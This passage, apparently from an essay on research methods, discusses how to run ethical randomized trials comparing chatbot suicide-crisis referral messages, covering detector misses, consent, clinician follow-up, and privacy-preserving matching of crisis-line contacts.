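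Most missed disclosures wouldn't be evasion, since detectors also miss people who have never seen a referral and merely express themselves indirectly. To estimate how much evasion referrals cause, researchers would compare users randomly assigned to the full message with users who had mostly seen the small link. If the detector missed 13% of disclosures in the first group and 10% in the second, the full message would account for about three percentage points. The reviewers shouldn't know which group a conversation came from. They should also keep any wording the detector missed confidential, since publishing it would teach others how to evade detection.

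Conversations don't show what users never typed. *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, a study that monitored people through repeated phone surveys, asked participants afterward whether they had thought about reporting a falsely low number or hiding suicidal thoughts, and, separately, whether they had done so. A chatbot company could ask the same questions in an anonymous survey.

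Coppersmith and colleagues looked for a similar effect in their data. If participants had been lowering their ratings to avoid ResourceBot, reported intent should have fallen during the two weeks, but it didn't. Participants also rated their comfort with answering honestly at 4.3 out of 5, although only 44 of the 74 completed that survey. They were anonymous and had been told that nobody was watching their answers, so they had little to fear from answering honestly. In other phone monitoring research, adolescents were more likely than adults to lower a high rating of suicidal intent after an automated message appeared. Some may have been correcting a mistake, but a trial that included teenagers should analyze them separately.

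### Comparing versions without withholding help

A trial that withheld referrals from some suicidal users would measure *e*(*n*) most directly, but it would be hard to defend. Comparing two versions of the referral that both direct users to help avoids most of this problem. The Koko trial did this by showing crisis services to its control group too. In California, both versions would also have to satisfy the state's notice requirement.

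Researchers have already run micro-randomized trials with people at much higher risk than most chatbot users. Syfrah (2023), a site that reproduces trial registrations, lists one with 103 adults whom two Massachusetts hospitals had admitted with suicidal thoughts. For four weeks after discharge, participants answered up to six surveys a day. When someone reported some suicidal intent, the app either sent or withheld reminders of ways to cope, at random. Either way, participants could open their full safety plan at any time. If they rated their intent at 8 or more out of 10, the app didn't randomize, and staff phoned them. The trial ended in September 2024, and the registration gives no results. A related trial, also listed on Syfrah, was due to finish on December 1, 2026.

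A chatbot trial could follow the same rules. The help link would stay on screen for everyone, and anyone who disclosed a plan or an intention to act would get the strongest response available. For people at moderate risk, the chatbot could show the full message 80% of the time and the small link 20% of the time. Qian and colleagues describe trials that similarly send the prompt more often when risk is higher and correct for this in the analysis. Compared with an even split, this design would give fewer people the weaker version, but it would need more participants to reach the same precision.

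The study should include people at high risk, because without them it can't measure how repeated referrals affect the people who matter most. In the *Consensus Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies*, 90.5% of the experts said that researchers should collect data from people at every level of risk, and 85.7% opposed making participants agree to conditions such as calling a hotline when in danger. All agreed that participants should know whether their answers could trigger an intervention, who would see their data, and that they shouldn't rely on the study to keep them safe.

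A company should ask for consent before a crisis, perhaps when the user opens an account, because a distressed user shouldn't have to read a long form. Many people will say no. About 40% of the eligible Drink Less users didn't consent, and those who refuse a chatbot trial may be the ones who distrust its referrals most. An ethics board might allow a company to compare two approved messages without individual consent if the company told users and let them opt out. A randomized comparison of two acceptable versions doesn't seem more dangerous than changing the wording for everyone overnight, which a company can already do without learning anything from it.

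Reviewers of missed conversations also need a plan for responding to what they find. A clinician may read a disclosure three weeks after it was written, and the person may still be in danger. The researchers should decide in advance when reviewers will contact someone, and tell participants what the policy is. A separate committee should be able to stop the trial if one version appears to do harm.

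Counting connected contacts requires data from the crisis line, which has promised its callers confidentiality. The simplest arrangement would be to attach a code to each button in the chatbot that identifies only the version of the message and whether it was shown early or late. The crisis line would count the answered contacts for each code and send back totals, without names or transcripts. It could withhold very small totals that might identify someone. This method would miss anyone who remembered the number and called from another phone. If one version made the number easier to remember, the trial would underestimate that version's effect.

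Matching phone numbers would catch more of these calls but carries more risk. The company and the crisis line could reduce that risk with a method called private set intersection. Each organization locks its own list with a secret key, then adds its lock to the other's list. A phone number on both lists looks the same only after both locks are applied, so the organizations can count matches without seeing each other's numbers. With the right version of the method, neither learns which individuals matched. They shouldn't exchange scrambled numbers instead, because a computer can scramble every possible phone number and look for matches. Even with the safer method, both should ask people for permission first, because someone who fears that a crisis line will pass on their details may not call.
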